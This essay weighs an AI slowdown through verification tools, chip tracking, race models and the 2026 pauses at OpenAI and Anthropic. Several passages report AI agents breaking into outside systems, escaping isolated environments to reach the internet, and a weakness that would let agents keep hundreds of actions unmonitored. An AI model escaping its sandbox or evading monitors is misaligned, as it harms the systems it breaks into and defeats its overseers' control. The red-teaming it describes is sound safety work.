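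Modern AI chips can also issue secure reports about the code they run, though these reports are still limited. An AI inspector could read sensitive records, report only whether the other side has broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased, but the other side could plant text designed to fool it. IFP therefore expects a robust system to combine several methods and compare their results.

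None of these tools is mature. IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on them, even by some optimistic measures. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to fund prototypes, and a contest in which teams run small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. This seems a sensible use of money, since the tools deserve little trust until people have tried to cheat them. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, roughly 1 per cent or less of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

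Even good tools might not be able to check what a computing job is for. One of IFP's mock agreements would allow trial-and-error training only if its purpose is to make models safer, and IFP warns that that purpose may be impossible to verify in principle. An international limit on the amount of training is therefore a more realistic goal than an international version of the safety share.

### Data centres that can serve but not train

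Countries could alter a data centre, instead of watching what it does, so that it can run finished models but can't train large ones. The AI Futures Project calls this inference-only retrofitting and relies on it in *AI 2040*. One way is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. A small group of chips can answer a customer's question alone, but training a large model across a data centre requires many groups to share their results constantly. An inspector could verify the limit by checking the cables and network equipment, without reading anyone's data.

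A developer could still use such a data centre to cheat. The fittings don't distinguish paying customers' requests from those of the developer's own research agents. The developer could also generate the attempts for trial-and-error training there and send them to a smaller hidden data centre that does the learning. The retrofit therefore has to be combined with records of who receives the output.

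Inference-only retrofitting isn't ready to use, and the AI Futures Project wants more work done on it before a slowdown. It says that without this work, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped training. Preparing now could make a later slowdown far less expensive by letting most of those chips keep serving customers.

### Chips that report where they are

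Verification also depends on knowing where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would require some way of tracking advanced US chips abroad. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so passage looked likely.

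In the toughest form of tracking in the bill, a trusted server sends a chip a message, or ping, and times the reply. Signals travel through cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away.

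The US chip industry's trade association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, a member, seems to have disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia representatives told him they could of course track chips, but never put this in writing. The same week as Eastland's report, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use software that can show US auditors where the chips are.

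The law may be weaker than the technology allows. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, examines the text that a House committee passed in March. That text gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement without any pings. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

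Even perfect location tracking doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. According to IFP, the White House has claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Location tracking would have correctly placed those chips in Thailand. Another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against such remote access. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, but a slowdown would have to cover those in the United States.

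A more ambitious chip would enforce rules on its own use. It might block its own connection to a large cluster, or stop working unless its licence was regularly renewed. This could prevent forbidden training, whereas location tracking only helps to find it. But the chip would have to withstand tampering by an owner who has years to take it apart. The Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, requires only location tracking or inventory monitoring.

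### A ceiling on monthly risk

The tools above measure chips and activity, which are only rough guides to danger. In the AI Futures Project's ideal arrangement, several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it under a ceiling, for example 1 per cent a month.

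The figure comes from the project's example of an 18-month takeoff. With three companies each running a 1 per cent risk every month, the total risk over that time is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

which is close to the 40 per cent that the project thinks the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. But the rule is meant to slow companies down. If the takeoff period lasted a year longer, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of 60 per cent, and keeping the total to 40 would require a ceiling of about 0.57 per cent. A monthly limit therefore controls the total only if the government also knows roughly how long the danger will last, or lowers the limit as the months go by.

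The project admits that a 1 per cent risk per month is enormous. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1 per cent a month is roughly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse.

A risk ceiling can account for things a chip meter can't detect, such as a model caught trying to pass its aims to its successor, or a company with no plan for a training run that goes better than expected. But it might miss slower problems, because a company that only has to keep next month's risk low has little reason to do research that would only be useful in three years. Such a company may also ignore the danger of a rival stealing or copying its models.

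This is the least ready of the tools. METR's existing assessments don't put a number on the risk, and assessors who did would probably disagree widely. If three assessors with equal weight estimated the risk at 0.2, 0.8 and 5 per cent, the average would be 2 per cent and the company would have to stop. Without the third assessor, the average would be 0.5 per cent and the company could go on. Whoever appoints the assessors would therefore have a lot of power over the result.

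### The Off Switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, wants governments to build an Off Switch, its name for a single system of technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI worldwide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues worked out the most complete version in their draft agreement for MIRI.

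Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed. It would monitor runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be housed in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. The coalition would also track the production of new chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI applications.

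The agreement addresses weaknesses that the separate tools leave open. Bringing the chips together makes hidden data centres harder to supply, and monitoring chip factories limits how many chips can go missing. Its limits also don't depend on anyone estimating risk or deciding whether a training run is safety work. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they warn that new methods of building AI could undermine it. They also acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

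The agreement would do more than preserve the option to slow down, because its limits would begin at once. A government that wants only that option could adopt the chip records and inspections without the ban. It would then have most of the Off Switch in place without using it, but the research that the agreement is meant to stop would continue.

### How the option wears away

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models over time, as researchers find ways to get the same capability from fewer calculations. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the limit achieves what would have needed *g*^*t* times as much compute at the start.

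The table applies this to a limit of 10^24 calculations. The last column assumes a cluster of 16 H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful calculations a second. This is the largest cluster that could fall outside the draft agreement's rules on facilities.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What a run at the limit is worth after three years, in starting compute | Limit needed by then to stay as strict | Time a 16-chip cluster would take to reach that limit |
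|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times the limit | 10^24 | 5 years |
| Threefold | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |
| Tenfold | 1,000 times | 10^21 | 2 days |

Suppose that when the limit begins, the most capable model has used 100 times as much compute as the limit allows. With threefold annual gains in efficiency, a legal training run could match that model after 4.2 years, and with sixfold gains after 2.6. Lowering the limit only helps if inspectors can enforce the lower figure. If the limit is lowered to offset sixfold gains, a cluster too small to need declaring goes from being nearly harmless to being able to exceed the limit with just over a week of training.

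IFP says that the efficiency of training compute may be improving at least tenfold a year. Companies achieved those gains while they were free to experiment at any scale, so progress under an agreement would probably be slower, especially if the agreement restricted research. A limit based on capabilities, unlike one based on compute, doesn't loosen as efficiency improves, but inspectors would have to test every model.

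Hardware outside the system, which the AI Futures Project calls dark compute, also gradually weakens the option to slow down. A hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous even if it never grows, because better methods make the same chips more useful. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to start looking for unreported data centres now, using satellite images, infrared sensing and records of chip sales, because tracking chips from the start is easier than finding them later.

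Chips already in use pose a similar problem, because their owners can't easily add tamper-proof hardware to them. If the world's stock doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a single company, requiring the hardware on new chips would leave only a quarter of the stock without it after a year and a sixteenth after two. But the old chips would still exist, and each year of delay in imposing the requirement would quadruple the number sold without the hardware. If an agreement also stopped the production of new chips, the share without the hardware would stop falling.

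A country that slows down alone also uses up its lead over rivals. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. It estimates that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation might, in the best case, extend that lead to more than two years. It recommends both partly because a longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down.

### Premature use and abuse

People who oppose this machinery often worry that governments would use it too soon. The worked example at the start shows when they have a point. Deploying was worth 2 + 15*u*, where *u* is the chance that the developer withdraws a harmful model. Now let *w* be the chance that someone wrongly forces it to withdraw a safe one, which loses the 10 it would have earned in period two and costs another 5. Deployment is then worth

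2 + 15*u* − 12*w*

In this case even a switch that stops safe and harmful models equally often is worth having. But if the model has a 0.1 chance of being harmful instead of 0.2, the value is 11 + 7.5*u* − 13.5*w*, and the same switch does more harm than good. People who think AI is very dangerous and people who think it is fairly safe can therefore disagree about building the tools even if they agree about how badly governments would use them.

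IFP replies that governments without good tools may act even more clumsily. If an AI disaster frightens the public, politicians will act, and the easiest measures are broad. New York has already paused permits for new very large data centres, and fourteen states have considered statewide moratoriums. Such bans stop harmless uses of AI along with dangerous research. Verification tools would allow a narrower limit, and some would be useful even without a slowdown. The ability to track chips, for example, could allow more exports to friendly countries.

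That reply is persuasive about a crisis but less so about ordinary times, when a cheap, precise tool is easier to justify using than a crude one. The AI Futures Project in fact wants moderate pacing to begin now as a pilot, partly because an early precedent would make later pacing easier. To reassure sceptics, a government could instead test the auditors and meters without enforcing any limit, though the project considers this second best.

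Governments could also abuse these powers. A government that can stop a training run can threaten a company that has criticised it, and one that can switch off exported chips can threaten another country. The AI Futures Project concedes that its risk ceiling is easier to abuse than its other proposals, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A minimum share of compute for customers applies equally to every leading company, and an official who lets a favoured company break it is easier to catch. The risk ceiling targets danger most directly but is also the easiest rule for a hostile government to abuse, which is a good reason to keep the cruder compute rules even if risk assessment improves.

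The design of the tools can also limit abuse. A chip that reports its location gives a government less power than one that needs the government's permission to run, and an inspector that can answer only yes or no can't pass on a company's secrets. IFP would reject any system likely to concentrate power in a few companies. It acknowledges that foreign governments may still distrust tools the US government helped to build. Ideally, IFP would involve other countries from the start, but it thinks the work is probably too urgent to wait for them.

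## Will developers and governments use the option?

Auditors and chip meters won't slow anything down if every developer fears that a rival will use the delay to overtake it. In the worked example at the start, waiting was worth 8 and deploying irreversibly was worth 2, but the example left out rivals.

Now suppose that a rival deploys its own model during period one with probability *q*. The rival's model is just as likely to be harmful, so the developer bears an expected harm of 16. It has also lost the market and earns nothing. Waiting is then worth

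(1 − q) × 8 − q × 16 = 8 − 24q

and it beats immediate deployment only if *q* is below 0.25. A longer wait raises *q*. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of launching each month, *q* is about 0.07 after six weeks but passes 0.25 before the end of the sixth month.

The calculation assumes that launching first removes the danger from the rival, which favors launching. If the rival is just as likely to launch even if the developer goes first, and its launch adds an expected harm of 16, deploying is worth 2 − 16*q*, and waiting is better until *q* reaches 0.75. If the developer can also still sell a safe model after the rival launches, waiting is worth 8 − 16*q*, which is better for any value of *q*. A rival is therefore a reason to hurry only if launching first would prevent the rival from launching or from capturing the market.

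### A race in which the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the theory of real options to explain why players might race even when they expect to lose by it. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

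leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a follower who has waited patiently suffers the catastrophe too. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better as soon as *V* exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

and *D* does not appear. A player with no rival would instead compare deploying with doing nothing, and would go ahead only if *V* exceeded

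[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

If *V* lies between these two values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, both players want to deploy first even though the leader expects a loss. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds back from a first strike survives, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back.

The table uses the numbers from the worked example, with π at 0.8, and assumes that deployment costs 2 and the winner takes everything. The last row is for a planner who counts both players' losses.

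| Who decides | Value of the prize needed to deploy, if *D* is 80 | The same if *D* is 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two racing players | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One player without a rival | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| A planner for both players | 42.5 | 82.5 |

Doubling the danger doesn't change the racers' threshold, but it widens the range in which they deploy at a loss, so Tan expects warning incidents to fail. A limited disaster may convince both players that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* doesn't affect who wants to go first. The disaster may also convince them that π is lower, which would raise the threshold, but halving π only raises it from 2.5 to 5.

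An incident can even speed up the race. Suppose each player believes its own system is safer than the rival's, say with π at 0.8 for itself and 0.7 for the other. Going first then seems to avoid an expected loss of 8, which exceeds the cost of deploying, so each player would launch even a worthless system to keep the rival from launching. The larger the danger, the stronger this motive. The same algebra also implies a more hopeful result, which Tan doesn't develop. If a player believes the rival is safer, with π at 0.9, its threshold for deploying rises to 12.5, and more danger makes it more willing to wait. Companies that publish good evidence of their safety work therefore give rivals a reason not to race them.

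### Does the danger really cancel?

The result depends on comparing leading with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy now. If the rival would have waited too, a player who holds back avoids the catastrophe for now, and *D* matters again. Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a different conclusion for players who can still choose whether to race. In that study, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's model describes a race that has already begun, and whether AI companies are in one depends partly on what they believe about each other.

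The winner-takes-all assumption is also extreme. Several companies have sold comparable models for years, and none has shut the others out. But relaxing the assumption so that the follower gets 30 per cent of the prize raises the racers' threshold only from 2.5 to 6.25, still far below 22.5.

A larger gap in the theory is that Tan finds the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, despite including equations for how the value of AGI changes over time and how safety improves with research. The model therefore doesn't calculate when a player should deploy or how much waiting is worth, and Tan leaves both questions to later research. The model explains why shared danger can fail to deter players, but it can't predict whether a company will accept a six-week delay.

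### Making the first mover pay

A regulator could make danger affect developers' decisions again by imposing a cost on the leader alone. Tan proposes requiring a developer to give collateral to an independent custodian before deployment. The developer would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong, because nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe.

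Tan finds that the liability must equal 2*D*, twice each player's loss (160 in the example), for the leader to deploy only when both players together expect to gain. Tan concedes that no company or country could post twice the loss from global ruin, but the rule could still guide collateral for disasters that people would survive. Smaller liabilities help in proportion to their size. For example, a liability of 40 raises the racers' threshold from 2.5 to 12.5.

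The formula doesn't quite match the proposal. In the formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 0.2. If the leader is certain to forfeit the collateral for deploying without a certificate, collateral of 32 has the same effect as a liability of 160 in the formula. The smaller sum is far more practical, but the scheme then depends entirely on the certificate, and nobody yet knows how to certify that a very capable system is safe. The 2 in the rule also counts only the two racers. With five players who would each lose *D*, the liability would have to be 5*D*, and including bystanders' losses would raise it further.

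Tan's other remedy is for the winner to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive 47 per cent of it to raise the racers' threshold to the planner's. Two companies might conceivably sign such a contract, but it is harder to imagine the United States and China, the players Tan mainly has in mind, doing so.

### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which has been in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the change was meant to avoid slowing its development. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument in June that a company pausing alone mostly changes who is in front.

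In the example's terms, the company promises to wait only when *q* is low. The rule is defensible, but it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the pledge will rarely apply.

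The new policy relies more on published safety goals with target dates, which Anthropic can change. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists those the company has finished, altered or retired. In May the company postponed the first phase of one security project, a study of what its work would look like under extreme precautions, from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more urgent security improvements. By then it doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. It continued the study anyway, and this small investment kept the option open. By October it was putting some of the necessary controls into operation and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

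Anthropic's handling of two other goals shows how much latitude this approach allows. It met one nearly three months early by building an automated system that matched or beat the best outside testers at getting past its biological weapons safeguards. It retired the other, which involved checking its training data and the alignment of its models, after admitting that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. The public can see each change and the stated reason, which is better than letting goals lapse quietly, but the company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a goal.

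### Four pauses in 2026

Both companies did stop some of their work in 2026.

| Developer | What prompted the pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra could carry out very serious cyberattacks | Trial-and-error training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the former, until 28 August for the latter |
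| Anthropic, summer | Its models' intrusions into three organisations during tests | Outside cyber tests and the riskier trial-and-error training tasks | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Trial-and-error training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a stricter standard for the next model | The start of the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks, until January |

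OpenAI's summer pause began piecemeal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI then reviewed its computing jobs one by one, restarting some under tighter controls and leaving many of Astra's paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It says this caused great cost and delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts put the cost of compute for investigating the break-in alone at $4 million to $15 million. Other research and product work continued.

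During the pause, OpenAI also wrote a stopping rule of the kind Adner and Levinthal recommend. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and nobody needs to predict what the breach will look like.

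OpenAI can hardly have been comfortable slowing down. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites reports that the company's revenue had grown 18 per cent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed that it was trailing Anthropic. In Tan's model, a company in this position would keep racing. But breaking into another company left OpenAI, and not its rivals, facing repairs, a loss of trust and possible legal action. Such incidents can therefore make one company more careful, even if they do little about a danger that all companies share.

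Despite the summer work, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI paused again. The company said it resumed trial-and-error training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting configuration errors and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's maintainers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew it was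 a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

That is a good result for 11 days, though it suggests that the systems had been unsafe for some time. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to question it in advance. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from their pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that neither organisation had verified this.

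### Waiting without an incident

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a company will use the option before something goes wrong. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. By Amodei's own account, the company had no long lead, so the delay went further than its February policy required.

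UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using its training delay to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. The company now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay will set it back by somewhat less than six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

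Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to investors' demands and the fear of falling behind. If AI systems did all the research and their ability doubled every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to 3.3 months, according to the equation used earlier for a nine-month rule. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 4.2 and 4.7 months. Safety research is exempt from the wait, so Anthropic also has to decide which projects count as safety research.

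*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The post accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Liu reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI in August, when online commenters wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Evaluators inside the companies could settle such doubts by recording, before a pause begins, the planned date and the conditions for restarting.

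The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Investors don't seem to have minded, as the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show that the market rewards caution, though, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches points out.

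Neither company stopped selling new models for long. Anthropic released improved versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), summarising a report by Axios, says staff at both companies were debating whether to stop training more advanced systems or keep them in-house. Neither had decided on a general halt. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. This commitment applies regardless of its lead over rivals, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is unacceptable.

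In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the deeper problem is Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier so that others copy its good practices. The strategy also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, so thezvi thinks it does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate. The pauses don't refute this, because although they made particular training runs safer, they were short enough for each company to keep its place in the race.

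### Paying for chips that stand still

The cost of a pause depends partly on contracts the developer has already signed. Companies that rent out chips often sell large blocks of compute on take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for the whole period even if it doesn't use the chips. Yicai, which published Liu's article, reported in August that Anthropic had signed a $10 billion compute agreement with a cloud start-up. If a contract of that size is take-or-pay, the developer owes the full amount even if it pauses.

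Suppose a developer rents 100 chips for 100 a month and stops a training run that used 40 of them. If it can cancel the rental of those 40, the pause saves 40 a month. Under a take-or-pay contract it owes the full rent anyway, so the pause saves nothing and managers will want to use the idle chips. But the rent is the same whether the 40 chips train a more capable model, serve customers or run safety experiments, so the contract doesn't favour capability research over safety research. It even makes safety research look cheap, because running it on those chips adds nothing to the rent.

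Developers have to pay for their compute, which pushes them towards uses that bring in money. Safety research doesn't do so directly, while serving customers does, and a developer counting on revenue from better models to buy next year's chips can't put off training them indefinitely. A short pause is much easier to afford. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, six weeks of its compute for training, research and internal use cost about $1.4 billion, so leaving all of it idle would be very expensive. But customers already want more than Anthropic can supply, so it could rent out much of the freed compute to them and might earn more during the delay than it would have otherwise.

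A pause of several years would be harder to afford than a short one, because revenue from today's models might not cover commitments made in the expectation of much better ones. Those commitments keep growing. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the newsletter that explained the company's summer slowdown, also announced that it had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. Developers that want the option of a longer pause should negotiate the right to resell chips or postpone deliveries before they sign, while the chip owners still want their business.

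### What governments have chosen

Amodei now argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough. According to WPXI, he wants a law blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. The companies are asking for rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves, as Tan's model suggests they should.

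The US government has so far declined to slow AI down. In late September President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it loses only some goodwill. Auditors might make it easier to confirm a pause, but the accord doesn't require companies to pause.

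After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed in the same month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The next exchange is due by November. Reuters and Axios described a dialogue, not a limit on development. The talks could still help if they make each side less afraid that the other is about to leap ahead.

How much monitoring would help depends on how close the race is. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can stop racing and decide on the merits. If it shows that the rival is nearly there, the other side may deploy an unsafe system at once to avoid losing. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the gains from AGI.

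### How long would the American lead last?

The case against slowing down rests heavily on China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The project's two estimates are compatible because Chinese companies would have to close the gap at their own speed. If they took a year to close an eight-month gap, they would be moving at two-thirds of the American pace.

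Stopping and slowing therefore have very different effects. If the United States is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its former pace, while China moves at a fraction *c* of that pace, China catches up after

L / (c − s) months

as long as *c* is larger than *s*. The table assumes an eight-month lead.

| American pace | Months until China catches up, at two-thirds of the old American pace | The same, if China matches the old American pace |
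|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 | 8 |
| One-third | 24 | 12 |
| Half | 48 | 16 |

American models keep improving during the extra months in the lower rows. After 48 months at half speed, they would have advanced as far as they now do in 24, whereas a full stop gives safety researchers 12 months with no new dangers from American laboratories. China's progress might also slow without new American models to learn from, or speed up if its government saw a chance to win. Any lead disappears if someone steals the weights, so Anthropic's work on protecting them would help make a later slowdown possible.

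Amodei argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would restart development and go as slowly as possible without losing.

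Lifland's plan risks part of the lead for a chance at a deal. According to the table, American negotiators would have 8 to 12 months before the whole lead was gone. Amodei's plan keeps more of the lead but works only if researchers can finish the safety research in the time a domestic slowdown allows. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems.

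## How should waiting be weighed against deploying now?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown should last, but any slowdown delays the benefits of AI. While a developer holds back a system that could speed up medicine, people die of diseases it might have helped to cure. Economists and philosophers have built models that weigh these losses against the chance that the system causes a catastrophe. Depending on the assumptions, the best choice in these models ranges from launching immediately to waiting decades.

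In an invented example, launching a new system today carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Spending a year on testing and safety research first lowers that chance to 8 per cent. Waiting therefore raises the chance of success from 90 to 92 per cent, a relative improvement of 2.2 per cent. Much of the disagreement below is about whether a year's delay loses more or less than 2.2 per cent of the value of a successful launch.

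### Waiting for a warning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. In their model, a disaster lies ahead with probability μ. If so, it arrives at a rate λ per year, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Each sector using the technology when the disaster arrives has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

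A sector should use the new technology this year only if

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

The sectors where the technology could do least damage should therefore adopt it first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology get stuck with it. The damage is between one and five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and a unit of output next year counts for about 4 per cent less than one today. They report only the time to full adoption, about 40 and almost 60 years. The other dates in the table follow from their equation.

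| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

The better technology starts earlier but spreads more slowly. Its possible damage grows with its abilities, so being unable to stop using it is worse. When a technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses little of it. This reverses the common argument that AI's greater promise makes deploying it more urgent. The reversal holds only where the possible damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors with smaller damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

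The long delays also depend on the less obvious assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. After ten years of growth at 2.6 per cent, it is only 6 per cent ahead, so little is lost by waiting. If it began 50 per cent more productive, about an eighth of sectors should adopt it immediately, and the last should adopt it after 29 years instead of 43. AI systems that are already much better than what they replace are closer to this second case.

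Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax on each use equal to the expected damage the company doesn't bear, or a ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

In the common case, the fall from 10 to 8 per cent corresponds to a λ of about 20 per cent a year. If the developer has an even chance of getting stuck, launching now instead of next year adds a 1 per cent chance of being stuck with a harmful system (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5). Suppose being stuck costs eight times the system's yearly benefit every year from then on. At a 4 per cent discount rate and with no further growth, that is a loss of 200 years' benefits. Launching now therefore gains one year's benefit but loses two on average, so the developer should wait. It should launch if its chance of getting stuck is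 less than one in four.

### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes they learn about it only by using the AI, and gets a very different answer. His model has two periods. A regulator chooses how widely people use AI in the first, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full use brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the AI is harmful, damage *d*. The chance of discovering the harm in time for the second period equals the level of use in the first.

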